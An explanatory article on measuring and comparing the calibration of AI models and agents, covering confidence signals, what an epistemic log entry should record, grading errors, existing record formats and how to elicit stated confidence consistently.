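# Comparing the calibration of AI models and agents from logs of their stated confidence

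## What calibration is and what a comparison needs

Calibration is the agreement between how confident a forecaster or an AI model is and how often it is right. A well-calibrated model is right on about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence, about 60% of those it gives with 60% confidence, and so on. Meteorologists used the idea long before it was applied to language models. *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (Dawid, 1982) explains it with rain forecasts. In the long run, it rains on about 30% of the days for which a well-calibrated forecaster gives a 30% chance of rain.

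Checking this takes a record of many answers, each with a confidence attached before anyone knew whether the answer was right. Suppose a model answers 30 questions:

| Stated confidence | Answers | Right | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 10 | 6 | 60% |
| 80% | 10 | 8 | 80% |
| 100% | 10 | 7 | 70% |

This model is calibrated at 60% and 80%. It is overconfident at 100%, because three of those ten answers were wrong. Over all 30 answers, its mean confidence was 80% and its accuracy was 70%, so its signed gap (mean confidence minus accuracy) was 10 percentage points. However, ten answers per row are far too few to judge its calibration. Even a perfectly calibrated model would get exactly eight out of ten answers right at 80% confidence only about 30% of the time.

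### Calibration, accuracy and discrimination

Accuracy is the share of answers that are right, regardless of the confidence given with them. A model can be accurate but poorly calibrated. Tao, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models*, tested 80 models on MMLU-Pro, which has hard multiple-choice questions in subjects from physics to law. They found that OpenAI's GPT-4.1 was accurate but poorly calibrated, while Qwen3-235B-A22B, an open model from Alibaba, was less accurate but gave more reliable confidence.

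Discrimination is how well confidence ranks right answers above wrong ones. The usual measure is AUROC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as one half. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance, and 1 is a perfect ranking.

Grimbly (2026), in *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence*, gives an example of calibration without discrimination. A model is right on 30% of the questions and reports 30% confidence on every one. Its calibration error is close to zero, but its AUROC is 0.5, so its confidence doesn't distinguish right answers from wrong ones. Dawid had made the same point about a weather forecaster who quotes the long-run frequency of rain every day.

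A model can also fail in the opposite way, by ranking its answers well but stating the wrong probabilities. If a model says 95% on every right answer and 90% on every wrong one, its ranking is perfect, but every answer it gives at 90% is wrong. This failure is easier to deal with, because a user with a good record of past answers can correct for it. Dawid reports a common suggestion that if it rains on only 20% of the days when a forecaster says 30%, the user can read 30% as 20%. Such a correction can't fix a poor ranking, however, because it keeps the answers in the same order. Grimbly points out that any strictly increasing correction leaves AUROC unchanged.

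In a small log from 2026, a model's stated probabilities showed a fair amount of discrimination and almost no calibration. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, asked OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra to list 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis, the study of curved spaces using differential equations. It was to choose ones that it had at least a 50% chance of settling, and to give a probability for each. It then attempted them all. The team dropped eight problems that already had solutions and five with faulty statements, which left 87. The model's mean probability was 61.7%, so if it were well calibrated it would have settled about 54 of them, but it settled nine (10.3%).

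The model was overconfident in every confidence band. It solved two of the 42 problems it had rated at 50–59% and three of the eight it had rated at 80–89%. Its ratings still ranked the problems well above chance, with an AUROC of 0.714. The 17 problems rated at 75% or more yielded four of the nine solutions, a success rate of 23.5% against 7.1% for the rest. A mathematician with a limited computing budget could therefore have used the ratings to decide which problems to try first, but not to estimate the chance of success. The AUROC is imprecise because it rests on only nine successes, some of which shared a proof strategy. The study also provides no evidence about confidence below 50%, because the model kept only problems it rated at 50% or higher.

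### Where the confidence comes from

Researchers measure a language model's confidence in three main ways. Stated confidence is a probability that the model gives in words or numbers, usually because the prompt asks for one. Token confidence is calculated from the probabilities the model assigns to the tokens (words and fragments of words) in its answer. For example, Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, take the geometric mean of those probabilities so that a long answer does not score lower just for being long. Sample agreement is how often the most common answer comes back when researchers ask the same question several times, with some randomness in the model's output. Grimbly drew ten samples per question.

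With a model that anyone can download, all three are available. Closed models run on their developer's servers, and an outsider sees only what the developer's interface returns. Hsiao (2026), in *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge*, tabulated which of them return token probabilities:

- Anthropic's Claude models never have.
- Google's Gemini did at version 2.5 Pro and stopped at 3.0 Pro.
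- OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 gave probabilities for up to 20 candidate tokens at each position, o1 and GPT-5 gave none, and GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 give up to five in some configurations only.

Since then, OpenAI's Astra has returned an error message for such requests, according to *Jev-as-a-Judge for RAG Claim Verification* (2026). The model list in *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) marks GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 as "verbal confidence only".

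Repeated sampling works on closed models, but it requires many calls per question, and it measures how consistently the model answers a question, which is not quite the same as its confidence in the one answer it gave. Tao and colleagues left it out of their 80-model study for these reasons. The remaining option is stated confidence, which takes a single call and works through any interface. *ConfidenceBench* (2026), a comparison of leading models, therefore asks each one for an answer and a probability from 0 to 100.

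Stated confidence and token probability are different quantities, so stated confidence can't substitute for the missing token probabilities. If a table set stated confidence from Claude beside token confidence from an open model, a difference in calibration could come from the models or from the way confidence was measured.

### The epistemic log

An epistemic log is a structured record with one entry per claim. Each entry holds the model's answer, the confidence it stated before anyone knew the outcome, the conditions under which it answered, and the outcome. "Epistemic log" is a descriptive term, not the name of an established standard. The practice draws on forecasting records, question-by-question benchmark data, and the traces AI agents leave as they work.

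Forecasters contributed the habit of fixing the terms of a prediction in advance. Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who studies forecasting, complained in a master class published by Edge (2015) that high-status pundits say dramatic things without "specifying the conditions, or a time frame, or likelihood", so nobody can assess how accurate they were. A forecasting record fixes all three before the event, so people and machines can be scored on the same scale. *Foresight Arena* (2026), a benchmark for AI forecasting agents, cites Brier scores from 2024 as reference points. The Brier score is the mean squared difference between confidence and outcome, so lower is better. Superforecasters, people with an unusually good record, scored 0.096, the general public 0.121, and the best language model without access to the crowd's forecasts 0.136. The model's score is long out of date, but the scale is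 still useful for comparison.

Benchmarks can supply a large volume of answers, but most results are published as one score per model, without the individual answers. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) argues for publishing every question, response and score, and supports this with OpenEval, a repository of more than 10.7 million responses from 444 models. In *Every Eval Ever*, Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026) offer a shared format for benchmark results and show why test conditions should be recorded. Different groups reported scores of 63.7 and 48.8 for LLaMA 65B on the same benchmark because they ran the test with different software. The format includes an optional file for each question's prompt, output, reference answer, score and other metadata. The listed contents don't include confidence, so anyone who wants to study calibration has to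 add it.

An agent is a model inside software that gives it tools, memory and instructions, and an agent trace lists what it did, step by step. The format of Batzner and colleagues can also hold these traces, including tool calls. Attaching a confidence to the steps is still at the proposal stage. *MARC* (2026), an Internet-Draft (a working document for discussion), describes a component that writes a structured record at each decision point, along with a shorter disclosure for users that includes a confidence band and the source of the uncertainty. *A global log for medical AI* reports that hospitals lack even a standard way to record who uses AI models, for whom, when and how, and proposes one.

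*Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (Marchal, Chan and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) proposes a related idea, that agents should supply an audit trail justifying their claims with the evidence, the tools, and the conditions under which the conclusion would no longer hold. An audit trail helps a reader judge a single claim, while an epistemic log records how hundreds of claims turned out and can help identify a model whose justifications all read well but whose answers are often wrong.

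### Reasons for comparing systems

The most obvious reason to compare calibration is to choose which system to use. Between two models of similar accuracy, most users would want the one that is right about 90% of the time when it states 90% confidence, and an accuracy leaderboard doesn't show which one that is. Marchal and colleagues observe that current models tend to be too confident, which makes it harder for users to think critically about what they read.

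Another reason is deferral. A clinic might let a model answer when it is confident and pass the remaining questions to a person. For that, the model's confidence has to discriminate between right and wrong answers. If it is also calibrated, the clinic can set the cut-off more easily. The amount of work a model can take over this way varies widely. Grimbly calculated that seven open models could answer 7.6% of exam questions in 16 African languages, starting with their most confident answers, without exceeding their error rate in English. The share might well be lower in practice, because the calculation sets each cut-off using answers already known to be right or wrong.

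Comparisons could also give AI systems public track records. *Design Sketches* (2025), from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, contains two related proposals. The first is reliability tracking for people and institutions. Software would collect a public figure's past statements, sample and timestamp specific claims, and sort them into factual claims, predictions and promises. It would then check factual claims against primary sources and predictions against what happened, and combine the results into a rating for each type of claim. Forethought estimates that assessing one person would cost between cents and hundreds of dollars. It expects trouble with vague claims, controversial subjects and people who delete statements that later look bad.

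The second proposal, epistemic virtue evals, is an open set of tests of AI models for calibration, clarity, precision, bias, flattery and manipulation, with regular leaderboards that journalists can read. The calibration tests would collect probability statements across many domains and score them with proper scoring rules, which give a model its best expected score when the probability it states matches its actual estimate. Forethought hopes that developers would train towards whatever the tests measure and that some users would choose models by the rankings, but concedes that most people would never look at them. It also suggests changing the methods from time to time so that developers can't simply optimise for the test. An epistemic log combines the two proposals by applying the record-keeping of reliability tracking to AI models. Both proposals are still sketches, and Forethought gives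 no evidence that either would lead people to pick better systems.

### What a fair comparison has to hold fixed

Calibration is a property of a model, a set of questions and an elicitation protocol together. The protocol includes every choice made in obtaining the confidence: the prompt, scale, timing, sampling settings and parsing of the reply. A calibration leaderboard suggests that each model has a calibration of its own, but the evidence is against this.

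One model may look better calibrated than another only because it answered more mathematics questions. Tao and colleagues found confidence more reliable in subjects that call for reasoning, such as mathematics and biology, than in law or history. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) describes models' stated overconfidence as "task-dependent rather than a single global model property".

The protocol can matter as much. Hsiao asked models to judge whether texts were faithful to their sources. With a plain prompt, GPT-5.2 had a lower calibration error than GPT-4.1, 9.7% against 11.2%. When the prompt also warned the models that they had been overconfident in the past, GPT-5.2's error fell to 5.8% and GPT-4.1's fell further, to 4.0%. Token confidence also depends on the protocol. Kim and Kang got different values for the same answers by changing the text that came before them.

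A fair comparison therefore has to fix the questions and the protocol, or adjust for them. Giving every model the same questions helps but isn't enough, because a question that is easy for one model can be hard for another, and difficulty affects confidence too. Khaitan and colleagues, who ran the conjecture study, would like to see it repeated with Claude Fable 5.1. If that model wrote its own list of 100 conjectures, as ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra did, it could come out better calibrated just by choosing easier ones.

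## What each log entry must record

An entry in an epistemic log needs enough detail for an outsider to reconstruct what question the model faced, how confident it was, and why somebody marked it right or wrong. The table shows two invented entries, one for a factual question and one for a checkpoint, a point in an agent's run at which it states a confidence. In the checkpoint entry, the agent is fixing a bug and must predict whether its fix will work.

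| Field | Factual question | Agent's checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Question identifier and text | hist-0412: "In what year did the Suez Canal open?" | repo-087, checkpoint 3: "Will your final fix pass all the hidden tests?" |
| Domain | History | Software engineering |
| Difficulty score | 0.12 (share of reference models that got it wrong) | 0.55 (share of reference agents whose fix failed) |
| Model version | Model A, release of 14 October 2026 | Model A, release of 14 October 2026 |
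| Reasoning effort | Low | High |
| Scaffold and tools | None | Scaffold B 2.3; command line and file editor, no web access |
| Prompt template | qa-confidence-4 | agent-confidence-2 |
| Time | 2 November 2026, 09:14 UTC | 3 November 2026, 16:40 UTC |
| Answer | 1869 | Yes |
| Confidence and when stated | 0.92, in the same reply as the answer | 0.70, after step 14, before submitting the fix |
| Evidence consulted | None | Four source files, results of the visible tests |
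| Grading rule | Year must be 1869 | "Yes" is right if all 22 hidden tests pass |
| Grader | Matching script 1.1 | Test runner 3.0 |
| Outcome and date | 1 (right), 2 November 2026 | 0 (wrong), 3 November 2026 |
| Status | Answered | Answered |

### The question

Each entry must record the text of the question as well as an identifier, because a benchmark's name doesn't determine exactly which questions a model was given. Batzner and colleagues re-ran fourteen benchmarks from HELM, Stanford's evaluation suite, to compare the new scores with the official ones question by question. They couldn't do this for one benchmark because the two runs had no questions in common. Both runs had followed the same procedure, but a change in the data-processing software had reordered the rows used to select examples. The team could detect the mismatch because their format stores a hash (a short code that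 changes if the text changes) of each question and its reference answer.

Each entry must record the question's domain, so that readers can check whether two models faced the same mix of subjects. It must also record a difficulty score, because otherwise it is hard to tell an overconfident model from one that happened to get hard questions. The score must not use the answers of the model being evaluated, because that model's mistakes would make its questions look hard.

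*AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases*, by *OpenEval*'s developers, measures a question's difficulty by the average score of many models. On 1,000 MMLU-Pro questions, leaving out all the models from each of the five largest developers in turn hardly changed the difficulty estimates, which had correlations above 0.99 with the originals. An evaluator can therefore probably exclude a model and its close relatives from the difficulty score without changing it much.

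### The model and its settings

Each entry must record the model's exact version, because model names are inconsistent. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that appears in different places as "gpt-4", "gpt-4-0613" and "OpenAI GPT-4". Only the second name identifies a dated version. A developer can change the model behind an undated name, so a log that uses one could mix the answers of two models. Each entry should also record the company serving the model, since the same model can give different outputs on different platforms. In the database of Batzner and colleagues, 98% of results don't identify the platform.

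Each entry must record the model's reasoning effort, which is how much it reasons before it answers. Users can set this on many models. Without it, a log could mix quick guesses with answers reached after long deliberation. Existing formats don't handle such settings well. In July 2026, EvalEval's *Review summary* collected comments on Batzner and colleagues' format. One reviewer asked whether runs of the same model with different settings should share an identifier. Another replied that a timestamp would keep them apart, but that there was no good way to label small differences in settings readably.

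For an agent, the scaffold (the software around the model) can change the results as much as the model does. Batzner and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 with two scaffolds on CORE-Bench Hard, which measures whether agents can reproduce published research. Switching from CORE-Agent to Claude Code made one model substantially more accurate and the other less accurate. If an agent's confidence doesn't change to match its new accuracy, its calibration changes too.

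The log should store the full prompt template, because adding a single warning to the prompt changed the models' calibration in Hsiao's tests. It should also store sampling settings such as temperature, which controls how random the output is. Published results often omit these settings. Reuel and colleagues found that 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric in their data lacked at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test.

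### The answer and the confidence

Each entry should keep the model's raw reply alongside the answer that a script extracted from it. Otherwise a bug in the script looks like a wrong answer from the model. The entry also needs the time of the reply, to show that the model stated its confidence before the outcome and to help establish whether the answer was already public by then.

A confidence of 0.9 is ambiguous on its own, so the entry should record whether it is stated confidence or token confidence, and when the model gave it. *MARC*, the proposed format for decision records, has separate fields for a system's estimate before it answers and its confidence in the answer it chose. *MARC* cites evidence that committing to an answer, and seeing it, can bias a model's confidence. It would therefore be unfair to compare one model's estimate from before it answers with another's from afterwards.

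The evidence field shows whether the model looked up an answer or recalled it. An empty field should mean that the model consulted nothing, not that nobody filled it in. *The Testimony Record* (Clifford, 2026), a proposed format for recording what automated systems believe and do, makes a similar distinction. Above the lowest level of conformance, each belief must list its evidence, and an empty list counts as a claim that nothing supports the belief. Clifford worries that a system with no way to state this would invent support to produce well-formed output.

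### The grade

The grading rule defines what counts as right, and the grader is the person or program that applies it. Both are especially important for scores between right and wrong. In an example entry published by OpenEval, GPT-4o marks a reply against a checklist and the score comes to 0.78. Measuring calibration usually requires an outcome of 0 or 1, so someone has to choose a cut-off. This reply counts as right with a cut-off of 0.7 but wrong with 0.8. An evaluator who picks the cut-off after seeing the results can make a model look better or worse calibrated.

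The date of the outcome matters most for predictions. Suppose a model gives a 70% chance to each of 100 events happening by the end of the year. It is perfectly calibrated, so 70 of them happen, half by the end of June. If someone scores only the settled questions at the end of June, all 35 count as right, and the model looks underconfident by 30 percentage points. Marking the other 65 as pending and scoring all 100 after the deadline avoids this error.

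Each entry must record a status that distinguishes a wrong answer from a refusal, a failed request or a reply that the script couldn't parse. Existing software sometimes merges these cases. One of the converters from Batzner and colleagues marks a reply as wrong if it finds no numeric score for it. In their HELM comparison, the official records for Pythia, an open model, contained empty replies on one reasoning test, each scored zero. When the team ran the model themselves, it produced real replies and scored above zero. The official zeros came from a fault in running the model, and a calibration study that treated them as wrong answers would have measured that fault.

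### Rules for keeping the log

Filling in every field isn't enough if someone can choose which entries to keep. Four rules guard against this:

- Fix the confidence before anyone knows the outcome.
- Never overwrite an entry.
- Set the full list of questions in advance.
- Keep refusals and failures.

Overwriting is especially risky with agents because their confidence changes as they work. The agent in the example gave its fix a 70% chance. If it lowered that to 2% after seeing the hidden tests fail, a log that kept only the latest number would make it look like an excellent forecaster. Each revised estimate should go into a new entry. Batzner and colleagues handle corrections similarly, linking each corrected record to the original, which stays in the database. They also propose flagging retracted records with a reason instead of deleting them.

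The list of questions prevents selective logging. Suppose an agent makes 100 claims but logs only the 60 that it made with 0.9 confidence:

| Stated confidence | Claims | Right | Share right | In the log? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 60 | 54 | 90% | Yes |
| 0.8 | 40 | 20 | 50% | No |

Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap between confidence and accuracy across confidence levels, weighted by the number of answers at each. The partial log has one confidence level with a gap of zero, so its ECE is 0. With all 100 claims, the ECE is 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.12, and accuracy falls from 90% to 74%. A reader can't detect the omission from the 60 logged entries, because they are all genuine and perfectly calibrated. A reader could detect it only by counting the missing entries, which requires a list made beforehand.

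Under Clifford's proposal, an outside authority can sign and timestamp a code computed from the entries. This proves that the entries existed at that time and makes later changes detectable, but, as Clifford points out, it doesn't prove that the record is complete or that nobody produced a second record and threw it away.

Logging can be selective by accident. A time limit may remove mostly hard questions, because they tend to take longer. A model that refuses whenever it is unsure can look well calibrated on the questions it does answer. The log has to include refusals, however the evaluator later scores them.

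An evaluator can't list all of an agent's claims in advance, because they depend on what the agent finds. The evaluator can instead fix when the agent must state a confidence, for example after every tenth step and before submitting its work. The list then consists of tasks and scheduled checkpoints, and the evaluator can notice a missing checkpoint as easily as a missing answer.

### Claims in free text

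The answer to a multiple-choice question is one claim, but someone has to decide how to divide a paragraph into claims. Suppose a model writes, with 90% confidence, that Marie Curie shared the 1904 Nobel Prize in Physics with Pierre Curie and Henri Becquerel. The year should be 1903. A grader who treats the sentence as one claim will mark it wrong, while a grader who splits it into four (the year, the field and the two co-winners) will mark three of them right.

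Splitting a sentence into claims also changes what the confidence means. If a model's confidence is 90% in each of four independent claims, its confidence that all four are true should be only about 66% (0.9 to the fourth power). Copying the confidence for the whole sentence onto each claim would therefore understate the model's confidence in the individual claims. It is better to split the text first, then ask the model for its confidence in each claim before anyone grades them.

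The same person or program should split every model's output into claims, following a written rule and without knowing which claims are true. The rule also has to cover obvious statements and ones too vague for a grader to mark wrong, such as "this may help some patients". Otherwise, a long-winded model could improve its record by adding ten easy claims to each difficult one. Clifford's format avoids part of the problem by requiring a standard identifier for each belief, so that software can match two entries about the same thing. This works better for facts about a customer's account than for an essay.

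### Grading errors

A wrong grade can look like overconfidence, and the effect is largest at high confidence. Suppose a model is perfectly calibrated, and it gives 1,000 answers at each of four confidence levels. The grader gets a random 5% of the grades wrong, in both directions:

| Stated confidence | Actually right | Marked right | Apparent overconfidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 500 | 500 | 0 points |
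| 70% | 700 | 680 | 2 points |
| 90% | 900 | 860 | 4 points |
| 99% | 990 | 941 | 4.9 points |

At 50% confidence, the grader fails 25 right answers and passes 25 wrong ones, so its mistakes cancel out. At 99%, there are too few wrong answers for that to happen. The model got 10 answers wrong, but the grader marks 59 wrong. A small rate of grading mistakes can hide whether a model is right 99% of the time when it says 99%. It can also distort a comparison, because it penalizes a model that gives most of its answers at high confidence more than a cautious one.

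A log that covers many models can help find grading errors caused by a wrong answer key. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* compares each model's result on a question with its score on the rest of the benchmark. Stronger models usually do better, but on a few questions in MMLU, an older multiple-choice benchmark, some of them did worse than weaker models. Such a question may have a wrong key, be ambiguous, or test something different from the rest of the benchmark. The paper also reports that even in MMLU-Pro, which experts had reviewed, some questions failed to separate strong models from weak ones.

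Checking grades by hand is the more direct method. The evaluator should check a random sample of all the grades at each confidence level. Rechecking only the confident answers marked wrong would catch undeserved failures but miss undeserved passes, which would make the model look better than it is. If the answer key is wrong on a question, the evaluator should regrade every model's answer to that question and keep the old grades in the log.

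### Existing formats

No format examined here has a dedicated field for each item in the two entries above. The formats fall roughly into two groups, benchmark formats, which record outcomes but not stated confidence, and proposals for recording automated systems' decisions or beliefs, which omit outcomes.

| Format | Model's confidence | Outcome | Other main gaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every Eval Ever 0.2.2 | No top-level field | Score, and whether the answer was right | Time of each answer |
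| OpenEval 0.1.0 | Token log-probabilities only | Score, with the metric and any judge model | Time of each answer |
| *MARC*, draft 02 | Numbers from 0 to 1, before and after answering | None | Question text, model version, time |
| Testimony Record, draft 01 | None; a belief is true, false, contradicted or unknown | None | Grading rule and grader |

Every Eval Ever, the format of Batzner and colleagues, is the most comprehensive. Its record for each question even includes how a script extracted the answer and whether an error occurred. However, it has no top-level field for confidence, and contributors can't add one. The "uncertainty" field in the separate file that summarises a run is for the statistical error of the benchmark score. Contributors could put a confidence in an optional object for notes such as subject and difficulty, but teams would first need to agree on a name and scale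 for it so that software could compare their records.

IBM Research's *Bringing a common language to AI evaluation* explains that the format also lets contributors leave fields blank, so that valuable data still gets in. This makes sense for an archive of old results, many of which come from leaderboards that never published the settings. Someone running a new calibration study knows the settings and could make the same fields compulsory.

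OpenEval can record token confidence, but it has no field for stated confidence. A log should leave a missing confidence blank, because a default value can be mistaken for a real one. In OpenEval's example entry, the reply from Gemini 3 Pro Preview has a log-probability of 0.0 and an empty list of tokens. A script that took the 0.0 literally would record 100% confidence, because a log-probability of 0 means a probability of 1. The zero is almost certainly a placeholder, since Google had stopped returning token probabilities by then.

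Both benchmark formats can store the model's full reply, so a researcher can still extract the stated confidence if the original prompt asked for one. Otherwise there is no stated confidence to extract, and asking the model now would produce a new answer under different conditions.

*MARC* comes closest to recording the confidence data that calibration needs. It requires a system to give a numeric confidence whenever it answers, plus a band of low, medium or high. Each organisation sets its own thresholds for the bands, so one system's "high" may mean something different from another's. The draft also doesn't specify how to calculate the numbers. Following the format therefore doesn't make a system's confidence accurate or comparable, as the draft acknowledges. It also advises against storing users' prompts unless there is a need such as an audit.

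MARC and the Testimony Record are Internet-Drafts that individuals submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops internet standards, but neither is a standard. Drafts expire after at most six months unless someone updates them. Draft 02 of MARC expired on 4 November 2026, and the Testimony Record expires on 9 March 2027. Both allow extra fields, so a developer could add a grade to MARC, or a confidence and a grade to the Testimony Record.

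A new study can probably start most easily from the question-level record in Every Eval Ever, recording the confidence, its type and the time in the notes object. The list of questions needs to be stored separately. Reuel and colleagues, whose reporting system uses the same database, leave commitments made before a test to preregistration systems, where researchers file their plans in advance. An evaluator can file the question list, prompt and grading rule there before the first model answers.

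## Asking every model for its confidence in the same way

The prompt that an evaluator files in advance is only one of the choices in the elicitation protocol. Each choice can change a model's measured calibration, and some affect one model more than another.

### Which signal to record

Kim and Kang tested how much token confidence depends on the text that comes before the answer. They used five open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters and four question sets, on trivia, science, common misconceptions and academic subjects. Each of the 20 combinations of model and question set had 734 to 1,155 questions. Each model answered a question once, under a prompt that asked for its best guess and the probability that it was correct. Kim and Kang then kept the answer, the stated confidence and the grade fixed, and calculated the token confidence for that same answer in different contexts.

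When the answer followed only the question (the bare context), the ECE of token confidence differed from that of stated confidence by .304 on average. When the answer followed the full prompt that had produced it, this difference changed by .287, almost as much as the original gap. The change of context also changed which signal was better calibrated in 8 of the 20 combinations.

The same answers had an average token confidence of .149 in the bare context and .732 under the full prompt. Their ranking by token confidence also changed, with AUROC rising from .568 to .757. The AUROC of stated confidence was .702 throughout, so stated confidence looked like the better discriminator in the bare context and token confidence looked better under the full prompt. Most of the change came from the instruction in the prompt. An instruction to give only a short answer, which didn't mention confidence,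 was enough to reverse the average AUROC gap. The shift also appeared in models of up to 72 billion parameters, but it was much smaller for most models when they answered multiple-choice questions with a letter.

This experiment compares two signals within each model, so it doesn't show which model is better calibrated. It does imply that a difference in token confidence between two models means little unless the evaluator measured both in equivalent contexts. Using the same prompt text doesn't quite make the contexts equivalent, because each model's chat template wraps the text differently. Qwen2.5's template adds a one-line system prompt, Ministral-3's adds a long one, and Llama-3's adds none. For a log, it's probably best to measure token confidence under the prompt that produced the answer, as Kim and Kang recommend for models that judge their own answers.

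Training also affects token confidence. Müller, Popovič and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails*, collected 685,000 long responses to science and mathematics questions from up to 20 open models. In most model families, instruction tuning (the training that turns a raw model into an assistant) had pushed nearly all the probability onto a single option, which rescaling cannot correct. The reasoning models gpt-oss and Magistral showed the same problem, while DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 kept some probability on the alternatives.

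Müller and colleagues also compared four signals on the same long responses. Two came from token probabilities, one was stated confidence, and one was sample agreement over ten attempts. Only sample agreement was well calibrated. Stated confidence clustered at a few high values and didn't track accuracy in instruction-tuned models, although some reasoning models did slightly better. However, sample agreement gives a confidence of 100% when a model makes the same mistake ten times.

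Tao and colleagues had a separate model rate how certain each response sounded, from words such as "probably" and "might". Across their 80 models, these ratings gave better calibration and discrimination than either stated numbers or token probabilities. However, the rating model becomes part of the protocol, and its errors affect every result.

Stated confidence and token confidence often disagree about individual answers. *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared the two in 30 open models on eight classification tasks and found an average correlation of only .135 across individual answers. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) suggests a reason. Activity inside the model just before the answer predicted about 20% of the variation in stated confidence, while activity just after it predicted about 75%.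 Stated confidence therefore seems to come from an assessment of the finished answer, not from the probabilities that generated it.

A comparison that includes closed models still has to rely mainly on stated confidence. Sample agreement is a useful addition if the budget allows, but it belongs in a separate column.

### Wording the request

Paraphrasing the instruction to answer a question usually has little effect on a model's stated confidence, while changing the request for confidence has more. *Calibration Is Not Enough* (Xia, Ulmer and colleagues, 2026) tested both on 11 models and four question-answering datasets. It measured the standard deviation of each model's stated confidence across prompts, counting only prompts that led to equivalent answers. The average was 1.4 percentage points across ten versions of the instruction to answer and 8.7 points across seven versions of the request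 for confidence. The paper reports these results as robustness scores of .986 and .913, which are 1 minus the average standard deviation. The seven requests differed in scale and format as well as vocabulary, so wording alone accounts for only part of the larger spread.

These averages include some extreme cases. Xia and colleagues asked a 123-billion-parameter Mistral model which element has the symbol Ti, using ten paraphrases of the instruction. The answers were equivalent, but the model gave 100% confidence five times and 0% the other five.

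Stated confidence can be steady without being informative. Xia and colleagues also drew ten answers to each question and grouped them by meaning. Confidence was nearly constant among equivalent answers, as it should be, but it also changed very little between answers with different meanings. It may depend more on how hard the question looks than on the answer. Ordinary calibration scores can miss this. In a simulation, a method that used only each question's difficulty, not the answer, had an ECE of .01 and an AUROC of .83. Kim and Kang found a similar weakness when they supplied the answers themselves, with models' confidence only 5.6 points higher for a correct answer than for another model's plausible wrong answer.

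When Zhang and colleagues put criticism, approval or irrelevant text before the task, all three raised stated confidence, and none brought it closer to token confidence. The models' scores also tended to bunch together when every example in the prompt had the same score. A prompt for comparing models should therefore be neutral, and any examples should show a range of scores.

The confidence prompt should also define the numbers. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) has models give an integer from 0 to 100 based on how likely the answer is to be correct, but its prompt describes 70 as "moderately confident". A calibration study's prompt would be clearer if it defined 70 to mean that about 70 out of 100 answers given that confidence should be correct.

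### Choosing the scale

Models mostly use a few values when asked for their confidence on a 0–100 scale. Dai and Wang (2026), in *Beyond 0–100*, tested six models on general knowledge, school mathematics and common misconceptions. Each model's three most frequent values made up 78% to 92% of its replies. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave 100 on 68% of questions and was right on 79% of those. GPT-5.2 most often gave 95, on 42% of questions, and was right on 85% of those.

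Dai and Wang then changed the scale, and every model had higher metacognitive efficiency on a 0–20 scale than on a 0–100 scale. Metacognitive efficiency measures how well a model's confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, given its accuracy. The gain was small for GPT-5.2 (.92 to .95) and larger for Llama 4 Maverick (.82 to .89). Part of it may come from the measure, which splits confidence into high and low at 90% or 95% of the scale, a cutoff that works slightly differently on different scales. On a 0–10 scale only a 10 is above 90%, while on a 0–20 scale both 19 and 20 are.

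Unusual ranges caused more problems. On a scale from 60 to 100, GPT-5.2's efficiency fell to .69 because the model kept giving numbers near the top. On a scale from 3 to 38, as many as 21% of one model's replies were clearly out of range.

Either a 0–20 or a 0–100 scale is reasonable, as long as every model gets the same one. The 0–20 scale moves in steps of five percentage points, so models can't use it to distinguish 99% from 100%, which matters if users will rely on the most confident answers. With either scale, the evaluator should publish how often each model used each value.

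### Before or after the answer

*CALIBER* (2026) distinguishes a model's confidence before it answers, which estimates the probability that it will solve the problem, from its confidence afterwards, which estimates the probability that the answer it gave is right. A model might reasonably report 60% confidence on first reading a mathematics problem and 95% after finding a solution that it can check, and both numbers could be well calibrated.

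*Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* compares confidence stated before and after answering, using 1,800 questions per domain. In nearly all settings, confidence stated afterward was better calibrated and better distinguished correct answers from incorrect ones. The improvement was usually modest and was largest in mathematics. Confidence stated after answering is therefore the default for a log of claims, while an estimate made beforehand is more useful for deciding which model should attempt a task.

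The later estimate can come in the same reply as the answer or in a separate call. *Beyond Calibration* (2026) describes a protocol with separate calls for confidence beforehand, the answer, and confidence afterwards. The prompt for the answer doesn't mention confidence, so the request can't affect the answer. This precaution may be unnecessary on simple tasks, since Zhang and colleagues found that removing the request for confidence didn't change accuracy.

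A separate call for confidence must quote the model's answer exactly. When Kim and Kang gave each model its own answers again, average confidence changed by at most 2.2 points in any of the 20 combinations. But on trivia questions, average confidence was 11.4 points higher for the dataset's main form of a correct answer than for an accepted alternative. Each model should also rate its own answers rather than a shared set. On questions they had got wrong, models were 4.4 points more confident in their own wrong answer than in another model's.

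### One probability or one per option

On a multiple-choice question, a model can give one probability for its chosen answer or one for every option. Suppose it rates four options separately, at 80%, 40%, 30% and 10%. These add up to 160%, although only one option can be right. Dividing each by the total reduces the confidence in the top answer from 80% to 50%. If an evaluator rescales some models' numbers but not others', the rescaling alone could create a difference in measured calibration.

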